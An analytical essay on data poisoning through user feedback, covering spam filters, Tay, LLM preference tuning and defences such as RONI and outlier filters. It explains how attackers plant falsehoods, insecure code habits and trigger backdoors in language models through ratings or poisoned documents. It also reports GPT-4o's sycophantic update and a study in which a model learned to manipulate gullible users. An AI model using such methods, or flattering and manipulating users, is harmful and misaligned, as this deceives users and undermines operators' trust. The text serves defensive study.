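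These results come from one artificial dataset, two sets of images and Spambase, which describes emails mainly by word frequencies. Except on the artificial data, the attacks designed for online learning beat an attack that ignored the order of the examples. They also did better than reversing labels. This is somewhat reassuring for the router, because a support worker with a correction button can only change labels. The stronger attacks kept the labels and altered the inputs, which is closer to what a malicious customer could do. But the customer would have to write a plausible email, whereas the simulated attacker could set each input number to any value within a permitted range.

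The simulated attacker also knew the learning algorithm and every example, including future ones. A customer or support worker cannot know what messages will arrive next week, so the experiments show what an exceptionally well-informed attacker could do and which designs are most vulnerable to such an attacker.

### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

Monitoring a classifier's accuracy and stopping updates when it falls may not prevent poisoning. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to evade this check. It begins with a long series of altered updates that keep accuracy roughly steady but make the model extremely sensitive to one particular batch of data. A single update on that batch then causes accuracy to drop.

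In the most extreme example, an image classifier was 82.09% accurate after 1,000 such preparatory updates. One more update, on a batch the researchers hadn't tampered with, cut its accuracy to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Those figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices send changes to the model's weights instead of sending examples. The attacker could submit false weight changes directly, which a correction button doesn't allow. In the simulation of ordinary online learning, he could only alter the images slightly. The largest one-step drop was about 12 percentage points. Without a change to the training procedure that a real attacker might be unable to make, it was about 11. An altered batch without preparation caused a drop of less than 3 points. When the attacker could alter only 10% of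 each batch, the largest drop was about 6 points.

Even the smaller drops could lead an investigator to blame the wrong person. If a similar attack worked on the mail router, the last correction logged before the drop might come from an honest user. Restoring the model to its state just before that correction would leave the hidden sensitivity in place.

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) found a simpler way for damage to stay hidden. The attacker changes only labels, as a malicious user would. In the paper's mathematical model, a "student" learns from correct labels supplied by a "teacher", and the attacker alters those labels before they reach the student, to pull it towards the attacker's target. The attacker can shift a label partway towards that target, but larger shifts carry a larger penalty. The parameter *C* sets the size of the penalty, so a lower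 *C* means a stronger attack.

For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the weights eventually settle at

**w** = **w**ₜₑₐ꜀ₕₑᵣ + *d*(**w**ₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ − **w**ₜₑₐ꜀ₕₑᵣ), where *d* = 1/(1 + *C*)

*d* measures how far the attacker has moved the student, with 0 at the teacher and 1 at the target. Suppose the attacker wants to reverse every label, so the target weights are the negative of the teacher's. The student's weights are then (1 − 2*d*) times the teacher's. When *d* is 0.4, they are a fifth the size of the teacher's but have the same signs, so the student still gets every label right. When *d* is 0.6, the signs are reversed and every label is wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% as *d* passes 0.5, which happens when *C* is 1.

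An operator who monitored only accuracy would get no warning before the collapse, although the classifier's raw scores would be shrinking towards zero. Accuracy falls more smoothly with smaller batches. Experiments on images showed the same general pattern.

Small batches also make the attacker's job easier if he has to shift all the labels in a batch to the same degree. For an attacker who looks only one step ahead, the average result is

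*d* = 1/(1 + *C*·*P*/(*P* + 2))

where *P* is the number of examples in a batch. If *C* is 1, *d* is 0.75 with one example at a time, 0.55 with ten, and close to 0.5 with very large batches. But if he can set each label separately, *d* is 0.75 whatever the batch size. Collecting corrections into larger batches therefore gives little protection against a user who decides how to mislabel each email individually, at least in this model.

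Margiotta and colleagues also address the main weakness in Wang and Chaudhuri's assumptions, which is that the attacker knows the whole future stream. They found that an attacker who looked only one step ahead could do about as well. However, in their main analysis the attacker can intercept every example, and he needs to know the current state of the model. A single support worker usually can't do the first and doesn't know the second. The threshold of *C* = 1 can't be converted into a number of false corrections, because *C* is a cost in the model and real users can't give a mail a fractional label such as "30% billing".

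### Doubts about poisoning in practice

These attacks took place in experiments, and Graham-Cumming doubted that poisoning was much of a threat to real spam filters. He noticed that companies' opinions tended to favor the kind of filter they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that poisoning worked against filters based on word statistics. Process Software, which sold a statistical filter, said that poisoning had little or no effect. Graham-Cumming's own project also used word statistics, but he reviewed the published experiments and ran one himself.

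Some of the evidence he reviewed supported the critics. In a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, adding common English words to spam made a filter more likely to reject good mail. Its precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. But he also cited work by Lowd and Meek in which retraining the filter stopped every attack they tried, even when the retraining data contained poison.

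His own experiment used a filter that automatically trained on its own classifications. He sent it extra spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, to dilute the evidence from genuine spam words. With 341,700 extra messages, the filter missed 101 of 3,417 real spam messages, and its detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. The attack took about 3,400 extra messages for each spam delivered. It also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

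Two years later, Nelson and colleagues did far more damage with 101 messages. The two results don't conflict, because Graham-Cumming added one new word per message to get spam delivered, while Nelson and colleagues added tens of thousands to block good mail. Graham-Cumming's experiment shows that one way of poisoning a filter is extremely inefficient, but it is weak evidence about other ways. His review also couldn't establish how often spammers were trying to poison filters, since most of its evidence came from attacks by researchers.

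### False reports at webmail providers

Better evidence that attackers do this in practice comes from webmail companies, which can examine their users' reports. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Spam or ham?*, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control compromised accounts, both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam those accounts received. The votes caused the filter to treat spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' internet addresses keep sending for longer.

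Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. This suggests a large operation, although how many of the flagged accounts were honest depends on how many accounts the researchers checked in total. With so many accounts, a spammer doesn't need any one of them to cast a suspicious number of votes. The votes may have worked mainly by improving the reputation of the sending addresses, rather than by training a text classifier on the messages' words.

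Gmail's case is similar. Bursztein, who described the false "not spam" reports there, wrote as a Google anti-abuse specialist and says the most advanced spammer groups regularly try this. A false report does a spammer little good unless the system uses it to judge later mail, so the spammers were almost certainly trying to change what the filter learned. But without a measurement of how Gmail's decisions changed, it's unclear whether they succeeded.

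Bursztein also describes feedback weaponization, in which attackers use feedback to get legitimate content penalised. They may want to hurt a competitor, take revenge or cover their tracks. In 2017, for example, users of the website 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores. This shows that large groups will abuse a feedback button, but not that a classifier learned anything, because any ranking that uses average ratings could fall this way without a trained model.

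### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a well-known case of users corrupting an AI system, is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours, after it posted racist and offensive messages. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

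Lee's statement doesn't establish that Tay learned the offensive material. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users reportedly produced some of the posts by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which a chatbot with fixed weights could do. Microsoft didn't disclose exactly what the flaw was. A company spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, 2016) that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition at least as well as learning.

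Other details make it plausible that Tay learned from users. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft had programmed Tay to learn from people, and that some of the offensive replies were Tay's own. eWeek reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive conversations itself. The BBC's *Tay* (2016) took Microsoft's apology to mean that the bot's views came from "nurture, not nature". But an original reply could also come from Tay's initial training data, or from offensive text earlier in the same conversation.

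Comparing a saved copy of Tay from before its release with one from when it went offline could have distinguished between these explanations. If Microsoft had asked both copies the same neutral questions in fresh conversations, and only the later copy had given offensive answers, that would have been strong evidence of learning. The public accounts of the flaw are too vague to show which explanation is right.

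## Corrections by rating and conversation in large language models

Suppose the company behind Kestrel adds a chatbot to its support page. The chatbot runs on a large language model, so it writes its answers instead of choosing a label. A customer asks what Kestrel is, the chatbot replies that it is a yearly payment plan, and the customer clicks thumbs-down. The rating shows that the customer rejected the answer but, unlike a corrected label, doesn't supply a better one. Because the chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed list, rejecting one answer leaves countless others.

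The customer may also have disliked the answer's tone or length. Like the "outage" correction, the rating applies to the whole text and doesn't show which part prompted it.

### From ratings to weights

Preference tuning adjusts a model's weights to make answers like those people rated highly more likely and answers like those they rated poorly less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training program scores them using several reward signals, then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects the resulting model.

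Some developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Others tune directly on the ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, use two direct methods, and both start from the same quantity:

*r* = ln(the answer's probability under the model being tuned / its probability under the original model)

When tuning begins, the two models are identical and *r* is 0. If an answer becomes ten times as likely, *r* rises to 2.3.

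The first method, KTO, works with single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For an answer with a thumbs-up, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = 1 − σ(*β*(*r* − *z*))

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, *β* controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in *r*, and *z* measures how much the tuned model differs from the original overall. For a thumbs-down, *r* and *z* swap places. Suppose the chatbot answers that Kestrel monitors servers, and a customer approves. With *β* at 0.1, the value Hillel and colleagues used, and *z* at 0, the loss starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.44 if the answer becomes ten times as likely. The training program calculates which small weight changes would reduce the loss and makes them.

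The second method, DPO, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

loss = −ln σ(*β*(*r*ₚᵣₑ − *r*ᵣₑⱼ))

Both losses measure changes relative to the original model. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 gains as much *r* as one that rises from 1% to 10%, although users would still almost never see the first answer. The gain in *r* alone therefore doesn't show how much an attack has changed what users see.

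### Why ratings looked safe

Hillel and colleagues list three reasons why developers thought it was low-risk to learn from users' ratings:

- Any one user's ratings are a tiny part of the total.
- Preference tuning was supposed to change a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, while leaving its knowledge alone.
- Users can't write the training text, because the model writes the answers and they only judge them.

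The researchers tested these beliefs by trying to teach a model falsehoods, such as that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. They also tried to teach it fake financial news and an insecure way of writing code. Most of their results come from Zephyr-7B, a small open model with about seven billion weights, tuned with KTO.

### Can ratings change what a model knows?

To test the second belief on its own, the researchers used access that no user has, putting the false statements directly into the tuning data as approved answers to plain questions. These examples made up 10% of the 2,000 in the data. The tuned model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

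Preference tuning can therefore change the claims a model generates, and an operator who checked only general ability would not notice. However, these figures are an upper bound because they come from tuning on ideal poisoned data. They are little evidence of what a user with a rating button could achieve.

### What an ordinary user achieved

The third belief is wrong because a user can strongly influence what the model writes. The user can supply a true statement and a false one, have the model choose between them, and approve only the false one. The logs then record the false statement as the model's own answer, with a thumbs-up. Hillel and colleagues tested how often models produce the false statement. Zephyr did so in 68% of samples, Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model, in about 47%, and GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, in about 43%.

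The damage was much smaller than with direct access to the data. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the results under KTO were:

| False lesson | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| The wag exists | Rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with a stronger version of the attack | Little or no effect |
| Fake financial news | Rose from about 34% to 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% of answers |

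The wag questions had two options, so a model that chose at random would pick the falsehood half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model lost its preference for the truth but gained little preference for the falsehood. Only the stronger version, in which the rated prompt also contained the question the attacker wanted to affect, made the model clearly prefer the falsehood.

When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, the model reverted to what it had learned before tuning. This happened in every test with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned, so even 2,000 malicious ratings weren't enough. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that more poison would close the gap. They may be right, but an ordinary user wouldn't supply half of all ratings.

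The gap between the two kinds of test makes sense given what the losses reward. In a made-up example, the original model writes "a wag is an African animal" once in a million answers and "there is no such animal" once in a thousand, and words its other answers differently. Tuning raises the first to one in 10,000 and lowers the second to one in 100,000. If a test offers only those two sentences, the model now favours the false one by ten to one, but it still gives that sentence only once in 10,000 answers to an open question.

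*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap in two models trained using DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make the models express negative opinions about AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

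The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of its answers to open coding requests after no more poison than was used in the failed wag attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it favour one existing habit over another. If so, the belief that tuning can't add knowledge was partly right about ordinary users' ratings, but it was no reason to consider them safe, because a coding assistant that starts to skip a security check is a serious problem for a company even if it has learned no new facts.

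The attack was also much weaker under DPO than under KTO, so the choice of tuning method seems to matter a good deal. For the same lesson, the rate on multiple choice was 11% under DPO and 51% to 65% under KTO. On open questions, the rate under DPO was 5%. The paper nevertheless describes the effects of the two methods as comparable.

All these results come from small models and a simulated pipeline. The honest ratings came from a public dataset, and a script assembled the poisoned examples, so they didn't have to pass any provider's filters. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

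### Does a crowd dilute one user?

The fake-news experiment was evidence against the first belief, that many users outweigh one. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time in multiple-choice tests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale, though with text written by the attacker rather than ratings. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) that made the models write gibberish. Planting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while planting 100 did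 not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a dilution effect. The researchers therefore also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the model the same. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

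Clean data may fail to dilute the poison because most of it is about something else. Hillel and colleagues suspect this of their honest ratings, which pushed the weights in directions that had little to do with the false headlines. For the same reason, a long record of billing mail doesn't protect the word "Kestrel" in a word-counting classifier. If customers give the chatbot a million ratings and 20 of them concern Kestrel, a saboteur has to outweigh only those 20.

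Adding clean data on the same subject can sometimes make poisoning worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added a patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as sevens. This figure rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without patches to the training data. The classifier almost never labelled new images without a patch as sevens.

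Before the clean images arrived, every 0 to 4 in the classifier's training data had a patch, so the false labels could be predicted from either the digits or the patch. The clean images ruled out the digits. The mail router could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a saboteur marks 100 outage reports as "billing", all of them about Kestrel. A router trained only on those might misroute outage reports in general. Once it also has thousands of correct labels for outages in older products, the name "Kestrel" becomes the best predictor of the false labels, and the errors are concentrated in the mail that the saboteur is targeting.

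Clarke and colleagues found the effect in language models too. It was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the poison, as the older view of dilution would predict. In one experiment, the poisoning needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to work, no matter how much clean data the researchers added.

Later training can also weaken the effect of poison. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether it would survive the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) did test this, with poison that made models favour one named thing over another. After training on instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while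 models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Poisoned ratings may lose less of their effect than poisoned early training text, because ratings usually enter near the end of training.

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in 2025 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even the most diluted case Hillel and colleagues describe had one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones. The evidence is enough to reject the argument that a small share of poisoned data must be harmless, but it doesn't show how many false ratings would change a commercial model.

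### Feedback in ordinary conversation

Most people never click a rating button, but they often react in their next message. They may thank the model, point out an error or ask the same question in different words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such reactions in two large public collections of conversations. One came from a site where people compare models, and the other from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. In the 109 conversations the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

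Praise was a poor measure of quality. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, partly because users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused. On the comparison site, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. A system trained to repeat every praised answer would learn to comply with harmful requests, even if the users who gave the praise did not intend to change the model for anyone else.

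Identifying feedback in conversations also introduces errors. Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify users' messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or no feedback, and it was right only 55% of the time on the fully labelled conversations.

They then used KTO to train two small models on responses that had drawn praise or complaints. Mistral-7B improved on both tests, though only barely on one. Vicuna-7B stayed about level on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and got worse on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. With data from the comparison site, its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

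A user's complaint often explains what was wrong with an answer, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which makes it more like a correction than a rating. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained and had a stronger model write two sets of new answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They trained the two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. Including the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 with the chatbot data, and from 6.53 to 6.68 with the other collection. Mistral's score rose with one collection and did not change with the other. On WildBench, including the complaint lowered the score in all four comparisons, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8.

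One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. Training a model to label axes before users ask for it teaches the model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are complete. A feedback memory could store the complaint with the situation that prompted it, but here training on the complaint changed the model's general behaviour.

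In these experiments, the researchers collected the conversations first and trained on them later. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, show that if a model updates its weights during the chat, a user can steer it towards unsafe answers through the conversation. *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can also poison the safety classifiers used to block dangerous requests, if developers keep updating those classifiers from a few new examples.

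### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the update had a problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

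The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer account, OpenAI writes that this signal is often useful, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past chats, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't publish a test of their effect alone, so it isn't clear how much.

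This happened without anyone attacking the system. Dilution gives some protection against one strange user, but none against a preference that most users share, just as a vote among three volunteers gives the wrong answer when all three misjudge the same message. The episode also weakens the argument that ratings are safe because they affect only style. Agreeableness is a matter of style, and OpenAI still treated the result as a safety concern, partly because so many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

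OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The company had tried the update on a small group of users, and their ratings and other measures suggested that they liked it. That was almost certain to happen, because OpenAI was judging the model by the same kind of signal it had just trained it on. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

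Average ratings can hide a worse outcome, in which a model treats some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a small model on feedback from simulated users, 2% of whom were gullible enough to reward manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. Averaging the ratings of all users would have been unlikely to reveal this, because the gullible users rated the model highly and the others had little reason to rate it poorly.

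## Checking a correction before it is accepted

An operator can screen corrections so that the classifier never learns from the bad ones. Suppose the mail router asks support workers to explain unfamiliar names, and one of them has to say what Kestrel is. The operator could ask four questions about the answer:

- Is it well formed? "K3str#l %%" isn't.
- Does it fit the label? If the router needs a type of product, "next Tuesday" is well formed but can't be right.
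- Is it true? "A yearly payment plan" is a well-formed answer of the right type, but Kestrel monitors servers.
- Would learning it hurt cases that the router already handles? Even a true correction can do this, as the passive-aggressive update on the first Kestrel mail showed.

A program can read a correction's text to check that it is well formed, and compare it with the old training data to check that it is consistent. It can also test whether accepting the correction makes the classifier worse on known cases. If the correction makes a claim about something new, checking whether the claim is true requires information from outside the text and the old training data.

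### CitySpec's validator

CitySpec's validator checks whether a new phrase fits the label the user gave it. The validator is a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained on phrases from existing city rules. Given the phrase without its sentence, it predicts which of the five labels the phrase should have. Uncertainty is estimated using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and is high if the prediction varies a lot depending on which parts are off. CitySpec rejects the phrase if the predicted label differs from the user's or if the uncertainty is above a threshold.

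With the threshold at 0.5, the results were:

| Input | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters and symbols | 2,000 | 100% rejected |
| Nashville street names | 2,107 | 91.40% accepted |
| Phrases from Nashville's rules | 596 | 92.12% accepted |
| Random numbers with units | 2,040 | 94.51% accepted |

The validator wrongly rejected about 181 street names, which is a modest loss. The results also suggest that it would catch most false labels on real streets. It classified over 91% of the names as locations with high confidence, so it should reject those names if a user submits them as times.

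The random strings are a much weaker test of security, because few attackers would submit gibberish. Chen and colleagues didn't report a test with invented street names. The validator would probably accept "Kestrel Avenue", since it has learned what street names look like but has no list of real streets. The last row of the table points to the same limitation. The researchers counted it as a success that the validator accepted most of the random numbers. That is right for a test of fit, but it also means the validator can't be checking whether the numbers are sensible.

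### The shield in front of the validator

An attacker can reword a phrase until the validator gives it the wrong label, then submit it with that label. Chen and colleagues tried 12 published methods of doing this automatically, and 10 worked at least some of the time. They then added a shield with two filters that checks each submission before the validator does.

The first filter looks for altered spelling. A language model trained on the city rules suggests what the user probably meant, and a spelling checker tries to turn the user's phrase into that suggestion with a few edits. If the checker has to change anything, as with "in the m0rninGs", the shield treats the phrase as malicious, and it would do the same with an accidental typo. The filter fails if the altered word never appeared in the rules, or if restoring it takes too many edits.

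The second filter checks meaning by turning the phrase into a vector, as a similarity lookup does. The vector for "at the gates" is 8.8 units from the one for "at the doors" and 15.0 from the one for "on the campus". A small classifier then checks whether the vector belongs with those of the legitimate phrases. This filter tends to miss typos because a misspelled phrase has a vector close to the original's.

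The table gives the success rates of four of the attacks:

| Attack | Validator alone | With spelling filter | With meaning filter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack (substitutes words suggested by BERT) | 94.00% | 61.39% | 7.91% | 4.31% |
| TextFooler (substitutes synonyms) | 90.17% | 39.81% | 5.04% | 2.39% |
| DeepWordBug (alters characters) | 82.73% | 1.43% | 1.19% | 0% |
| CLARE (replaces, inserts or merges words) | 43.14% | 18.50% | 6.91% | 2.38% |

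These are large reductions, but the attacks weren't designed to get past the shield. The attacking programs could query the validator without limit, but the researchers ran the phrases through the shield only after they were finished. A real attacker could adapt to both. Chen and colleagues argue that the shield is hard to attack directly because outsiders can't see its language model, its settings or the collected rules. However, the rules come largely from public city documents. An attacker could probably also find out whether the shield had accepted a phrase by entering it again and checking whether CitySpec had learned it.

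The shield wrongly rejected 3.09% of legitimate phrases on average, but the legitimate phrases tested appear to have already been in CitySpec's city knowledge. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the shield would reject legitimate new terms, which online learning is meant to add.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the result for the meaning filter alone, which rejected 31.32% of legitimate entity phrases. Even if that filter made no mistakes on the other four labels, its average rejection rate for legitimate phrases across all five would be over 6%, and putting another filter in front of it can only add rejections. Perhaps the researchers loosened the meaning filter once the spelling filter was handling typos, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

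### What people got past the shield

Chen and colleagues also asked the 18 people in their user study to try to fool CitySpec. The participants produced 147 entries they considered malicious and 25 they considered harmless. (The paper gives the total as 178, which leaves six unexplained.) CitySpec rejected 116 of the malicious entries, or 78.9%, and none of the harmless ones. Because there were only 25 harmless entries, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about 11%.

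The paper reports that CitySpec caught 87.23% of attacks, but this rate leaves out two kinds of attack that mostly worked. In one, participants replaced words with others that sound similar, such as "plain ticket" for "plane ticket", and CitySpec missed 9 of 11. In the other, they gave absurd quantities, and CitySpec missed all three. Removing those 14 attacks leaves 133, and 116 out of 133 is about 87.2%. But the 116 still includes the two sound-alike attacks that CitySpec caught. Without them, the rate is 114 out of 133, or 85.7%.

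One of the absurd quantities was a noise limit of "7k dB". A jet engine at close range produces roughly 140 dB, so this limit would permit any noise. But "7k dB" is a well-formed quantity and fits the slot for a limit, so a check of form and fit would accept it. A table of reasonable ranges would catch this entry but not a change from 55 dB to 75 dB, which could matter far more to the neighbours because people might not notice it.

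### The truck company

To explain the need for a shield, Chen and colleagues describe a truck company that wants to use a road called Charlotte Pike during the evening rush hour. A rule bans trucks there between 5 and 7 pm on weekdays, and the company tries to defeat it by giving CitySpec false location or time data.

Suppose the company answers CitySpec's question about the time with "from 5 AM to 7 AM on weekdays". The spelling filter has nothing to correct, the meaning filter is unlikely to reject the phrase because it closely resembles real time phrases, and the validator should accept it as a time. A false location would probably pass too if it was the correctly spelled name of another street. The shield would therefore fail to stop a simple version of the attack that the researchers use to justify it.

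This lie wouldn't poison the shared model, because CitySpec's long-term learning stores phrases with their labels, and "from 5 AM to 7 AM" really is a time. It would damage only the formal version of this one rule. To poison the model, the company would have to teach it a false label, such as that "Charlotte Pike" is an entity, which the validator is well suited to catching. CitySpec's checks give some protection against false labels, but a company that can enter false content can corrupt a rule without changing the model.

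### Measuring the harm from a correction

Nelson and colleagues' defence for SpamBayes, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how training on a new message affects the filter. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on the test messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if the average harm is too great.

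The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. It caught every attack message and flagged none of the ordinary spam. On average, every attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 such errors. RONI can therefore stop attack messages that users have correctly labelled as spam, which majority votes and trust scores can't. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 might narrow with more varied mail.

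RONI failed against the focused attack, in which the attacker wants to block a particular future message. The old mail used in the test contains few of the words in that message, so the harm doesn't show up.

A new product causes the same problem. Suppose the router's operator uses RONI on the first Kestrel mail, with test mails from before the launch. None of them contains "Kestrel", so the test can measure only the effect on other words, such as "renewed" and "plan". The true label, "outage", weakens the link between those words and billing, which may cause some errors. The false label, "billing", strengthens that link, so RONI would be more likely to reject the true label than the false one.

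The operator could fix this by adding Kestrel mails to the test set, but someone who understands the product would have to label them first.

### Rejecting outliers

A system can also reject corrections that look too different from what the classifier has learned. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) describes a system that doesn't train on an example if the current model gives the user's label a probability below some threshold. The paper tests this on handwritten digits, with an attack designed to make a classifier confuse sixes and nines. Without the defence, the attack raised the error rate on those two digits from 12% to 25%. With a threshold of 0.1, it had no visible effect.

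The researchers warn that a threshold set too high makes the classifier adapt less well to real changes. If the router gives the first Kestrel mail a 5% chance of being about an outage, a threshold of 10% will block the support worker's correction. A saboteur's confirmation of the wrong label, "billing", will pass because the router already gives that label a 95% chance.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared three rules for rejecting outliers. Each example is a list of numbers **x** with one of two labels. The defender computes the average example for each label from an initial set of clean data, which the attacker can't touch. Let **c** be the average for the label that the new example claims to have, and let **d** be the difference between the two averages. The rules reject an example if one of these scores exceeds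 a threshold:

- norm: ‖**x**‖, the overall size of the example
- distance to centroid: ‖**x** − **c**‖, its distance from the average
- Slab: |**d**·(**x** − **c**)|, its distance from the average in the direction that separates the two labels, multiplied by the length of **d**

The norm rule was the weakest. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker can always steer the classifier towards a chosen target under this rule, and that bringing it ten times closer to the target takes only a fixed number of extra examples. Slab, the strongest rule, was tested against attackers who tried to reverse a classifier by adding 80 to 200 examples at the end of the stream. It could block them while still accepting 70% to 80% of the honest examples.

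In a more realistic test, attackers supplied 10% of the stream, and the evaluation included every intermediate classifier. The error rate was usually lowest when the threshold let through 70% or 90% of the honest examples. Stricter thresholds discarded too much useful data, and looser ones admitted too much poison. The four datasets were tumour measurements, two image sets and film reviews. The reviews, the only language data, had the highest error rates.

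Two artificial problems in the paper help explain why some tasks are harder to defend. Both use the norm rule, with one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. In the first, each example has a single feature, and the classifier can learn the whole classification rule from any honest example. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. In the second, each example contains only one of 10,000 features, and the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. Rare words in mail resemble the second problem, because the router learns nothing about Kestrel from a mail about invoices.

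Slab also has a blind spot for new words. In a made-up example, "renewed" and "plan" each appear in 50% of old billing mails and 10% of old outage mails. "Monday" is equally common in both, and "Kestrel" appears in neither. The difference **d** is therefore −0.4 for "renewed", −0.4 for "plan", and zero for "Monday" and "Kestrel". With a threshold of 0.5, two mails about Kestrel outages would have these results:

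| Mail | Score if labelled "outage" (true) | Score if labelled "billing" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| "No Kestrel since I renewed my plan on Monday" | 0.72, rejected | 0.40, accepted |
| "Kestrel has been down since Monday" | 0.08, accepted | 0.40, accepted |

Slab rejects the correct label for the first mail and accepts the false one. It accepts both labels for the second. "Kestrel" doesn't affect any of these scores, because the initial data contains no evidence about it.

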